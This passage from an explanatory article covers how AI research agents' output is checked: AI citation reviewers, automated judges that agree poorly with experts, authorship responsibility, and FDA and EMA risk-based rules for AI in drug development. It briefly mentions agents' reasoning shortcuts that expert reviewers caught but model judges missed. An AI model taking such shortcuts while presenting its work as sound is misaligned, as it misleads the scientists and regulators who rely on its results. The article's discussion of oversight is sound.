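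Developers hope that other AI systems can do some of the checking. Claude Science, for example, includes an agent that reviews citations and calculations before the user sees them, R&D World reports. Such checks suit clearly defined errors, but automated judges agree much less well with experts about the quality of reasoning. Ren and colleagues' panel of models missed many of the shortcuts that human experts identified. R&D World also reports that Anthropic's life-sciences lead advises against letting Claude run "open-loop", or without human review, on clinical trials and dealings with the drug regulator.

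An automated reviewer also can't take responsibility for a mistake. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. The scientists who use them must oversee the agents carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the work. By this standard, a scientist who published an agent's unchecked result would have failed to oversee the agent properly, even if the result were correct.

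### How regulators match evidence to risk

In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed judging whether an AI model is credible enough for a particular purpose, rather than setting one level of accuracy for every use. A company first defines the question and the model's exact role in answering it (the "context of use"). It then assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can collect more evidence, reduce the model's role or stop using it for that purpose.

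The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence, and on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. A company wants to use a model to identify low-risk trial participants, who could go home instead of staying in hospital for monitoring. If the company relies on the model alone, the model's influence is high, and a participant wrongly sent home could die. The company would need strong evidence that the model is reliable for these participants.

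In another example, a model checks whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right amount. A mistake could still harm a patient, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of the vials before releasing them. The model has less influence, so the risk is lower and the company needs less evidence. Removing an independent check therefore raises the standard the same model has to meet.

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) took a similar approach in their ten joint principles for AI in drug development, published in January 2026. The principles call for a clear context of use, human-centred design, and testing in proportion to the risk. They also cover models already in use, which could become less accurate with new data or different patients.

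The FDA's draft does not cover drug discovery, so a company could use a system like Co-Scientist to choose candidate drugs without showing that the system's reasoning is credible. The candidates would still have to go through laboratory tests and clinical trials. The draft applies when a company wants to use a model's output as evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, for example to replace some of the measurements in those trials.
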